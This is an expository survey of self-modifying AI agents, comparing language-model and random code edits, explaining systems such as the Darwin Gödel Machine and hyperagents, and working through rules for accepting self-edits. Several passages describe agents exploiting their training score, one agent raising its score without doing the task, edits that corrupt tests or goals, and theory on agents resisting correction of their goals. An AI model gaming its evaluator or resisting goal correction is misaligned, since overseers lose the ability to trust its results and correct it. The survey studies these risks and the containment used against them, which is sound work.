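The measurements on C and Java programs are a better guide to random edits in an agent's scaffold, the code around its model, than Gan and Isola's results, which apply to small changes in the weights of a large pretrained model. The weights' tolerance of such changes doesn't protect a self-modifying system like the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which edits its scaffold, because one missing bracket there can stop the whole agent.

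The two parts also depend on each other. The scaffold can read the model's tool requests only if they are in a particular format, and Gan and Isola found that random changes to the weights can alter how a model formats its answers. On GSM8K, selection favoured copies with the right format because the checker required it. If new weights are tested only on mathematics, a copy that solves more problems could pass even though it no longer writes tool requests that the scaffold can read.

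## Edits proposed by language models compared with random edits

Today, agents that edit their own scaffolds use a language model to write the edits. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, argue that this removed a bottleneck, because earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, while a language model greatly narrows the search to changes that might work. Measurements support this, but they also show that many of the model's edits fail or make no difference.

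### Learning from the edits people make

Programmers usually keep their code in a system that records every change as a "diff", a list of the lines removed and added, with a short message about its purpose. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a model trained on diffs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model learned to predict the diff from the file and the message. It was scored only on the diff, which encouraged it to learn editing rather than memorise files.

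The team requested each edit by giving the model a program and a message describing the change. In their main experiment, the programs built simulated walking robots, and the message was one of three picked at random, such as "Small change to make_walker function". These edits, combined with selection, turned one mediocre design into hundreds of thousands of working programs.

A language model writes a diff one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, which helps when an improvement needs several changes at once. A random operator chooses the second change independently of the first, so the small probabilities of getting each one right multiply, as they do when a program has several bugs. A model that has just corrected one name in a function is much more likely to correct the next. If each of five corrections has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are in place, the model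 gets all five right in 59% of attempts. It can also rename a function and update every call in the same edit, which avoids a broken intermediate version.

### The 4-Parity test

Lehman's team tested this on 4-Parity, a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs. The first four each misnamed one variable in the sum, and the fifth changed the divisor from two to three. An operator had one edit to produce a version that passed the tests.

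A standard mutation operator from genetic programming succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs rose, and at five bugs it had no successes in 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million weights could fix all five. Its success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which was a different kind of mistake from the first four.

The test suits a language model well. The right names are easy to work out from the rest of the function, and parity is a common exercise that the model had probably seen. The test also allows only one edit, so the bugs can't be fixed one at a time, though doing so might not have helped the random operator much. If the wrong names don't exist elsewhere in the program, Python stops with an error until all four are right, so the first three corrections don't improve the score. A version with only the fifth bug left gives the right answer for 5 of the 16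 possible inputs.

The test shows that a model can make several matching changes together, but it gives little evidence of how often a model improves a program that already works.

### Speeding up a Java program

Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, compared language model edits with random edits on JCodec, a Java video library. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave the model a block of code, asked for five different versions, and used the first. They tried three prompts: a simple one, a medium one with the project's name and formatting instructions, and a detailed one that added an example of a useful change. Only 2 of the nearly 2,000 edits from the simple prompt passed the tests, so the comparison below excludes that prompt.

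The team first made 1,000 edits of each kind without any selection. The following table leaves out edits that returned the original code.

| Kind of edit | Edits | Passed all tests | Passed, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, delete, replace or swap statements | 967 | 91 | 80 |
| Insert a command that ends a loop or function early | 860 | 166 | 161 |
| Model, medium prompt | 645 | 292 | 154 |
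| Model, detailed prompt | 606 | 230 | 110 |

With the medium prompt, 45% of the model's edits passed, compared with 9% and 19% for the two standard kinds of edit. But more than a third of the model's 1,000 attempts returned the original code, and nearly half of its passing edits were duplicates. When duplicates were excluded, inserting commands at random produced slightly more passing edits than the model.

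The team then ran a local search for edits that made the program faster, again trying about 1,000 edits of each kind. With the medium prompt, 520 model edits passed the tests and 164 of them reduced the running time. Only 105 of the edits that copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements passed, but 71 of those reduced the running time. The statement edits also gave the largest saving, 508 milliseconds compared with 395 for the model edits.

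The best result from 1,000 edits depends heavily on luck, and some of the smaller savings may be timing noise. A random deletion can also save time by removing work that the tests don't check. Even so, the experiment shows that the pass rate is a poor measure of an edit operator, because rewriting a statement in an equivalent form passes the tests but often doesn't improve the program.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

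The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the agent's scaffold and keeps the weights of its language model fixed. The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects. The starting agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

1. The system draws a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
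2. The parent proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tries the new agent on 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, the system tries it on 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.

Zhang and colleagues calculate a weight for each possible parent. If α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, the weight is

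w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only 20% but has no working children has a weight of 0.047, so the system picks it almost as often.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on the SWE-bench subset rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Useful edits included a tool that replaced a chosen piece of text instead of a whole file, and a procedure that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. The gains didn't depend entirely on the original model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%.

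Nearly half of the edits left the agent unable to do basic code editing. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two restricted versions.

| Version | Best score | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| The system always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 32.5% |

These failure rates are high for deliberate edits, especially because passing the check requires only basic editing ability. They can't be compared directly with the 36.8% of random edits that were neutral in the C programs, because adding a feature usually changes much more code than moving one statement. But they show that knowing what an edit is for doesn't ensure that the edited program works.

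The second row suggests that evolved agents also make safer edits than the starting agent does. In runs of 80 agents, the percentages correspond to 41 working agents versus 26. That difference is fairly large, but agents from the same run share much of their code, so they aren't independent evidence.

Edits that pass the basic check can still lower the score. The line of agents leading to the best one included two such drops, at rounds 4 and 56.

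### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn an agent's logs into an instruction for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit any of the program's code, including its own. The meta agent has access to earlier agents and their results.

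The system still chooses parents at random, favouring those with high scores and few children that compiled. It first tests each new hyperagent on a small set of tasks, and an agent that fails them scores zero on the rest.

On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the new system's median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement from 14.2% to 30.7%. On a task outside programming, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the new system's median accuracy rose from 0 to 71%, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine's stayed at 0. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the starting score exaggerates the gain.

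In the same study, the original meta agent tried to improve a task agent that graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The task agent initially scored zero, again because of its answer format. After 50 rounds of editing in each of five runs, the median score of the best agents was still zero, even though a language model wrote every edit. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training did substantially better on the same grading task, so the editing procedure around a model can matter as much as the model's ability to write code.

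### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that does well on a benchmark is not necessarily a good starting point for further edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* calls this the mismatch between performance and "metaproductivity", an agent's potential for self-improvement. Its system edits the code of coding agents and evaluates a possible parent by the results of the parent's clade, meaning that agent and all its descendants.

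Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its descendants have solved only 6 of 30. Agent B has solved 4 of 10, and its descendants 18 of 30. A has the better score, but B's clade (B and its descendants) has solved 22 of 40 tasks, compared with 12 of 40 for A's.

The system then chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, which narrows as results accumulate, and it picks the agent with the highest draw. In the simplest version, a clade with s successes and f failures has the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). The draws for A average 0.31 and those for B average 0.55. B usually wins, but A still has a chance, and an agent with few results has a larger chance than its average alone would give it.

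The system also decides when to make a new agent and when to test an existing one on another task. It makes a new agent whenever

N^α ≥ the number of agents,

where N is the number of task results so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α above). With α = 0.6, for example, 200 results are enough for about 24 new agents. This saves the system from testing a weak agent on dozens of tasks before moving on.

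### Giving the editor more evidence

The *Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps these selection rules but gives the model more information for each edit. The older systems based each edit on the record of one attempt at one task. The new system can also make two other kinds of edit.

- In a "reaction-norm mutation", the agent compares its own records on two tasks, at least one of which it failed, and looks for a weakness behind both results.
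- In a "cross-lineage hybridization", it compares its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. It writes its own version of whatever worked, so no code passes directly from one agent to the other.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, with 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents for each system. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley method 73.3% and the Mendel method 78.3%, so the two methods differed by only three tasks. The difference was much larger on 60 Polyglot tasks, where the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley method 77.9% and the Mendel method 93.2%. Removing either new kind of edit lowered the Mendel method's Polyglot score to between 74.6% and 79.7%.

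The runs were too few to measure these gains precisely, but a test on new tasks supports the main result. Agents that had evolved on Polyglot were then tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The Mendel agent scored 26.7%, up from 16.7% for the starting agent. The Huxley agent scored 13.3%, so the edits that had improved its Polyglot score seem to have slightly lowered its score on SWE-bench Pro.

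### Degrees of direction

An accompanying mathematical model shows how more evidence can make an edit more directed. It treats an agent as a set of parts, each right or wrong, and supposes that a failed task draws suspicion to certain parts. The chance of a repair is then

s × the share of suspected parts that are faulty,

where s is the chance that the editor repairs a faulty part once it has picked one.

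Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 parts are faulty. An edit to a random part hits a faulty one 5% of the time. If the agent fails a task that uses ten parts, one of them faulty, an edit to one of those ten has a 10% chance of hitting the faulty one. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only three parts, an edit to one of those three has a 33% chance. But if the failures have different causes, comparing them could lead the editor to the wrong parts.

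A proposed edit is directed to the extent that its value can be predicted. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) measured how well a simple formula could predict that value before anyone ran the edited agent. GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed edits to a small scaffold that wrote a solution to a programming problem, ran tests and retried once. In each run, the researchers tested the agents produced by 96 of these edits on 16 tasks, four times each. They then fitted the formula, which used the parent agent's score and eight numbers summarising the edit's text.

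The formula's ranking of the edits had a correlation of between 0.18 and 0.34 with the measured ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a formula with that correlation would pick the better of two edits about 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of this weakness must come from measurement error, since 16 tasks are too few to rank similar agents precisely. The formula was also very simple, so a better predictor might succeed. But the same experiment gives other evidence that the value of a model's edits is uncertain. In the first round of each search, the model proposed eight edits to the starting scaffold, and Darzi and colleagues tested both the first proposal and the one their formula ranked highest. Average scores over twelve runs, in per cent, were as follows.

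| Model and tasks | Starting scaffold | First proposal | Highest-ranked proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 81.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 22.2 | 25.2 |

HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems. The first proposal is in effect an unselected edit from a language model, and on average it made no clear difference. A random change to the scaffold's code would probably do much worse. But the improvement came from choosing among the proposals, even with a weak predictor.

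The formula's advantage over a full search was less clear. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the search that used the formula ended at 87.0%, compared with 85.1% for Huxley-style selection and 84.2% for a search that ranked edits by the parent's score alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the formula search ended at 86.6% and Huxley-style selection at 86.5%. All the searches used the same number of test runs, but fitting the formula took more than four-fifths of them. That left enough to try only 24 more edits, while Huxley-style selection could try 144 or 176.

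### When a model keeps making the same edits

The duplicates in the JCodec experiment point to another weakness of model edits. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) studied this weakness by having a language model change a program 300 times in a row, keeping every valid change without selection. The programs controlled a simple agent on a grid, in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?"

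The team counted the different programs in each chain and the different program structures, ignoring which command, test or direction filled each place. Changing "if there is a wall ahead, turn left" to "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward" gives a new program with the same structure.

In 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 differently worded prompts, the median chain contained about 10 structures. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Chains with a standard random operator, which replaced a randomly chosen part of the program with new random code, contained about 143 structures and 270 different programs each.

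The wording of the prompt had a large effect. A request for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 structures in 300 steps, while a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140, almost as many as the random operator. Similar wordings sometimes gave very different results, so it was hard to predict which prompts would work. Results also varied between models. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 6 programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini produced up to 225 structures when it reasoned before answering. The team tested each of these models with only four prompts and didn't repeat the runs, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

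The comparison favours the random operator in one respect, because it could replace most of a program in one step, while many of the prompts called for only minor changes. New structures also aren't valuable in themselves, and an operator that wrote a completely random program every time would score very well on this measure. Gurkan and colleagues didn't measure what the programs did, and the language they used was much smaller than Python.

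The result still matters for self-editing agents, because running a model for longer adds little if it keeps proposing variations of the same few designs, however good each proposal looks. Test results may help break the pattern, because a new failure gives the agent a reason to try a different edit. The Gurkan experiment can't show how much this helps, since its chains had neither tests nor selection.

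### What randomness still contributes

All four self-editing systems rely on chance, mostly to decide where to make the next edit. When Zhang and colleagues changed the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it always edited the best agent, its final SWE-bench score was 39.7% instead of 50.0%. Random selection sometimes returns to a weaker agent, which can lead to a better one later, as happened after the drops at rounds 4 and 56. The Mendel system also chooses the kind of edit at random.

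Randomness also lets a language model propose different edits from the same information. Darzi's team got eight different proposals per round by using a fairly high "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. A model that always picked the most likely word would tend to answer the same prompt with the same edit, even after that edit had failed.

Random edits to the code itself are most useful where a model's training data is a poor guide. Lehman and colleagues point out that genetic programming can in principle search any kind of program, including kinds missing from that data. Brownlee's team suggests combining model edits with standard random ones, which makes sense because the random edits found the largest saving in their experiment.

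Random edits need many trials, so they work best on programs that are quick to test. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce and test 80 agents, or roughly four hours each. At that rate, 10,000 trials would take nearly five years.

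## What is at risk when the program being edited is also the editor

Unlike a web server, an agent that edits its own code, such as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, needs to be able to edit code to repair itself.

When a program edits itself, a single edit can change how it makes and judges every later edit. A separate tool avoids this risk because a bad edit harms only the copy being edited. The tool still works, so it can discard the copy and try again.

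Suppose a program contains the function `largest`, a function that proposes edits, a function that tests them, and the list of inputs and right answers that the tests use. It produces its next version with this code:

```python
def next_version(program):
    candidate = program.propose()
    if program.test(candidate) >= program.test(program):
        return candidate
    return program
```

Here `propose` returns an edited copy of the whole program, and `test` runs the copy's `largest` on the full suite of three checks and counts how many it passes. An edit can change any of these parts.

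### One bad edit to each part

Suppose first that an edit changes `c > m` to `c < m` in the task code, `largest`. The edited function fails all three checks, so the program keeps its current version. Even if the program accepted the bad edit, a later one could reverse it, because the code that proposes and tests edits would still work.

One run of the hyperagents described in the previous section shows this kind of damage. A hyperagent's stored notes recorded that its accuracy at predicting conference decisions had dropped from 61% to 52%, and that it was now accepting 94% of papers. According to the notes, an earlier change had overcorrected. The next edit rewrote the prompt with stricter grounds for rejection.

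Suppose an edit deletes the line in `propose` that writes changes into the copy. `largest` still passes every check, so the program adopts the edit. From then on, every candidate is identical to the current version, so the program can't restore the missing line. It still gives right answers, so its users may not notice the fault.

Partial damage to the editing code can leave a system that still makes edits, but worse ones. Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to mathematics grading and also tested the editing procedure and the task code separately. With the evolved editing procedure and the original task code, 50 rounds raised median accuracy by 62 percentage points. With the evolved task code and the original editing procedure, the gain was 10 points, although that figure is very uncertain.

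An edit to the testing code could make `test` return 3 every time. Because `largest` still works, this edit passes the old version of `test`. After that, every candidate, however badly broken, ties with the current version and replaces it. The program now keeps every edit, which usually ruins software within about ten.

One rule in Lenat's Eurisko earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable ideas. The rules could also modify any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually put a small core of code where they couldn't change it.

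Finally, an edit could change the list of right answers, which represents the program's goal, so that the expected answer for the inputs 1, 2, 3 becomes 2. The program checks this edit against the old list too, and `largest` passes, so the edit is kept. But under the new list, the correct function passes only two of the three checks, while the version that ignores `c` passes all three. If the program finds that version, it will adopt it and then reject any edit that restores the correct function, even though the testing code still works.

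The suite checks only what `largest` returns, so the bad edits to the proposing code, the testing code and the goal all count as neutral when the program makes them. To catch them, a test would have to check whether the new version can still make and judge edits and still has the same goal.

In a real agent, the code that performs tasks and the code that makes edits can overlap. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same agent to solve coding tasks and to edit its own code, so damage to its editing tools will often lower its score on those tasks too. But an agent that reviews papers could lose the ability to edit code and still review papers just as accurately.

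Goals can also depend on other parts of the system. In the online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper described below, one commenter proposed keeping an AI's goal and reasoning code fixed while letting its beliefs change, but acknowledged that the goal makes sense only in terms of those beliefs. For example, an agent told to protect "customer files" could still delete them if an edit to its memory changed which files it put in that category.

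### When a small risk repeats

Suppose each edit a system adopts has an independent 0.1% chance of causing an unrecoverable failure. The chance of surviving n edits is then 0.999^n, which is about 37% for 1,000 edits.

| Risk per edit | Survival after 100 edits | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

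This problem was one motive for research on "tiling" agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. When Yudkowsky announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), he argued that a self-modifying AI shouldn't face a significant, independent chance of catastrophe with every edit. He considered average scores on test problems unsuitable for judging edits that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets goals.

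An average score can hide a rare disaster. If an edited version does irreversible damage on one task in 1,000, a test on 200 randomly chosen tasks has an 82% chance of missing it. The version may also score better on average than its predecessor. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 tasks with no such failure.

Yudkowsky suggested that something like mathematical proof might be appropriate for some of these edits. If the axioms are true and the reasoning is valid, the conclusion is true, no matter how many proofs came before it. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the axioms describe the system correctly. In the ideal case, the system then has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 edits and the same chance of surviving a million.

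An agent that approves a successor by proof faces the Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb. The agent has to trust conclusions that the successor will prove later, but a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. In the simplest design, the agent can therefore approve only successors that use a weaker proof system than its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this in some settings but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

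*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) describes another way around it, for a simplified case. Before accepting a successor, the program must prove that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself would. An exact copy trivially meets this condition, so the program can approve a copy of itself. The argument that the program never loses still assumes that the arithmetic it uses for its proofs is sound.

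The main weakness of the case for proof is that a proof about code assumes that the hardware runs the code as described and that the formal statement of the goal captures what people meant. If either assumption is false, a thousand proofs may all be worthless for the same reason. The choice is then between many small risks that accumulate and one shared risk that may be hard to estimate. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work.

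The calculation also assumes that the risk of each edit never falls. If that risk started at 1% and dropped tenfold with each edit, the total risk would never exceed about 1.1%. A system that learned from its failures might reduce its risk this way, at least for a while, but there is no reason to expect this from random edits alone.

External backups are a more practical safeguard. Suppose each edit has a 0.1% risk of causing a permanent failure without backups, and a separate program that stores old versions can undo 99% of these failures. The risk per edit then falls to 0.001%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 edits rises from 37% to 99%.

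Keeping old versions can also help a system make progress. When Zhang and colleagues made each new hyperagent replace the one before it, median accuracy on paper review was zero, compared with 71% for the full system, which kept an archive. Results varied widely between runs, and the archive also lets a system explore several lines of edits, so recovery from damage doesn't explain the whole difference.

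A backup helps only if someone or something outside the damaged system notices the failure. A crash is easy to notice, but a changed goal may not be, especially if the system evaluates itself by the new goal. If edit 50 damages the tests and nobody finds out until edit 400, the most recent backup contains the same fault. The operator has to go back to version 49 and discard or recheck the 350 edits made after the faulty one.

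### Would an agent protect its own goal?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. An agent deciding whether to adopt a new goal would judge the change by its current goal. A future version with a different goal would probably do less to achieve the current one, so the agent has a reason to refuse.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, a utility function gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An action can change the outside world and can also replace the agent's policy or utility function. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

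u(next outcome) + γ × (value of what follows),

where u is the utility function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later outcomes count.

The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future, and on which policy it expects to follow.

| Type of agent | Judges later outcomes by | Expects to act by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either policy, with the same result | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
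| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt's team describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and, because of a bug, can also type a command that sets its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent would use the command, because every future would then get a perfect score. A realistic agent would not, because it currently values winning at chess and its later self would have no reason to win.

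The proof for realistic agents compares keeping the present policy with switching to another. If the new policy would act worse after some observation that might occur, switching has a lower expected value, so an agent that always picks the best action won't switch. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent therefore keeps its original goal even if people stated it wrongly, and would resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

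All of this assumes that the agent never makes a mistake in choosing. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, let each choice fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. In the worst case, the value that the agent loses from step t onwards is

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any agent could obtain.

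With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.5 after 500 steps, and the full 100 after about 920. It grows because of discounting. Losing everything from about step 920 onwards counts as a loss of only 0.01 when measured from the first step, so an edit with that effect is within the permitted error.

A perfect optimiser with a slightly inaccurate goal doesn't deteriorate in this way. With the same γ and an error of up to 0.01 in its utility function, it can lose at most about 2 out of 100 at any step. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and not every imperfect agent will do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody outside corrects it.

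Omohundro's argument and Everitt's theorem for realistic agents don't cover random edits, because both concern an agent that predicts what a change will do before deciding whether to make it. A random operator edits without predicting the effect, so it can change a goal the agent would have chosen to keep, or damage the code the agent would have used to choose. The two results still suggest that a competent agent wouldn't run a random operator on its own goal.

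Everitt's ignorant agent comes closer, because it may damage itself by accident. But the theorem shows only that such an agent has no reason to avoid the damage, not how often the damage occurs. A system that filters random edits through an imperfect test is more like the agent that Tětek and colleagues studied, because a small error could let through an edit that does serious harm much later.

### What present systems keep out of reach

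Developers mostly protect current systems by keeping some parts outside the code that an agent can edit. In the main experiments with hyperagents, an agent could change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the procedure that proposed new edits. It couldn't change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from manipulating the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

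Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents' code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing power. They withheld the final test tasks from the agents. They point out that this stops the test answers from leaking but doesn't stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the training score.

This boundary limits the damage from a bad edit to an agent's internal testing or record-keeping code. One hyperagent, for example, wrote its own tool for tracking scores over time. A bug in that tool could lead the hyperagent to propose worse edits, but couldn't change the official scores that decided which agents became parents.

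A hyperagent joins the archive if it compiles, even if its editing procedure is broken. It may even be more likely to be selected as a parent, because under the parent-selection formula an agent whose children never compile is ten times as likely to be chosen as an equally good agent with nine working children. This wastes rounds but doesn't end the search, because the other agents in the archive still work.

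The Darwin Gödel Machine guards against changes that break the editor by admitting only new agents that can still edit code. This check doesn't ensure that agents keep pursuing the intended goal, and the system's developers reported that one agent improved its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example in which protecting one part makes damage to another harmless. A learner must find a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions. It can rewrite the code that chooses its questions, but not the check that decides whether a question is worth asking.

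Suppose a rule adds up some of a whole number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets 0, 1 and 1. These answers fit a rule that adds the last two digits, but also one that uses only the third digit from the end. The question about 6 was useless because its answer followed from the other two.

The protected check rejects 6 and substitutes 1, which distinguishes the two rules. If an edit broke the question-choosing code so that it always proposed 6, the check would fall back on a list of good questions supplied in advance, and the learner would still find the rule after three answers.

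That guarantee depends on a correct description of the possible rules. Lu proves that no general procedure can always work out such a description from arbitrary program code, even when there are only two candidate programs. For simple families of rules, a person can write the description and prove it correct, but the reliability of the check then depends on that person's work.

A fixed evaluator has a similar limitation, because agents may learn to exploit a mistake in it that they cannot correct. Zhang and colleagues have run preliminary experiments in which hyperagents could also edit the rule for choosing parents, and they suggest making the evaluation editable in future work. That would let a system correct flaws in its evaluator, but bad edits could then damage the evaluator too.

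## Rules for deciding which self-edits to keep

An acceptance rule, or gate, determines whether a proposed edit replaces the incumbent, the version now in use, based on scores from an evaluator that the agent can't edit. The rule can result in a false acceptance, where an edit is adopted though it is no better than the incumbent, or in the rejection of a real improvement.

The chance that an accepted edit is an improvement depends on the proportion of proposed edits that are improvements, as well as on the test. Suppose a test accepts 90% of improvements and 5% of all other edits. If 1 in 1,000 proposed edits is an improvement, 100,000 edits include 100 improvements, and the test accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 4,995 of the other 99,900 edits, so only about 2% of the accepted edits are improvements. If 1 in 5 proposed edits is an improvement, the same test accepts 18,000 improvements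 and 4,000 other edits, so about 82% of the accepted edits are improvements.

In general, the share of accepted edits that are improvements is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of proposals that are improvements, s is the chance that an improvement passes, and f is the chance that any other edit passes. The following table keeps s at 90%.

| Other edits that pass | Real improvements among accepted edits, if 1 proposal in 1,000 is one | If 1 proposal in 5 is one |
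|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 64% | 99.8% |

Even with a test a hundred times stricter, the poor proposer has a worse record than the good proposer has with the original test. Stricter tests usually also reject more improvements. If a test passes only 10% of improvements, the good proposer makes 50 proposals for each improvement that passes, and the poor one makes 10,000.

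Combining tests helps if their errors are independent. For the poor proposer, requiring an edit to pass two tests, each of which passes 90% of improvements and 5% of other edits, raises the share of improvements among the edits kept from 2% to 24%. A third test raises it to 85%. But tests often miss the same faults. For example, an edit that deletes a feature none of them covers can pass all three.

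*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a validation rule with a high-probability guarantee. It also bounds the chance that generating a pool of edits and then validating them produces an improvement.

### Keeping any higher score

The simplest rule, often called greedy, is to keep an edit if the edited version scores higher than the current one. This takes little computation, but a higher score does not guarantee that the edit improved the agent.

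Suppose an edit changes an agent's results on 8 of 40 test tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the edit makes no difference on average. The score rises if at least five of the eight are gains, which happens 36% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the greedy rule would adopt about 36 such edits.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the greedy rule for keeping edits to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever looks significant. In its experiments, another language model edited the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models. The greedy rule scored each edit on the same 40 problems, and the adopted edits were then tested on 120 separate problems to see whether they had really helped.

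In one experiment on school mathematics, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. With the model of 1.5 billion weights, the greedy rule adopted 3.4 edits per run on average, and 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate problems. In another experiment, no large improvement was available, but the greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of those were false acceptances, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

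The check used only 120 problems, so some edits counted as false acceptances may have been small improvements. The greedy rule also removed the harmful instruction and ended with the same average gain as a stricter rule, 57 percentage points. So a high rate of false acceptances doesn't always lead to a poor final score, especially when one edit matters much more than the rest.

### Undoing changes that did not pay

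Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm evaluates a change by what happens after the system adopts it. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that collects rewards over a single lifetime. Before making a change, the learner saves the old settings on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest entry first. The stack also records the time and the total reward at earlier checkpoints.

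At each checkpoint, the learner compares its average reward per hour since the latest change with the average since the change before that. If the more recent average isn't higher, it undoes the latest change and repeats the comparison one change further back.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points in its first 100 hours and then adopts edit A. By hour 200 it has 250 points, and it adopts edit B. By hour 300 it has 370.

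| Period | Average points per hour |
|---|---|
| Since edit B | 1.20 |
| Since edit A | 1.35 |
| Since the start | 1.23 |

The agent undoes B, because 1.20 is less than 1.35. It keeps A, because 1.35 is more than 1.23. If R(t) is the total reward by time t, and the surviving changes began at times t₁, t₂ and so on, then after every checkpoint

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

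An edit also gets credit for later edits that it made possible, because the average since that edit includes everything that followed it. The greedy rule cannot give this credit.

The guarantee covers only past rewards. Each surviving change marks the start of a period with a higher average reward, but the change may not have caused the increase. If the tasks had become easier just after hour 200, the agent might have kept B even if B did nothing. The agent also has to run with each edit before judging it, so a harmful edit does damage before the agent can remove it.

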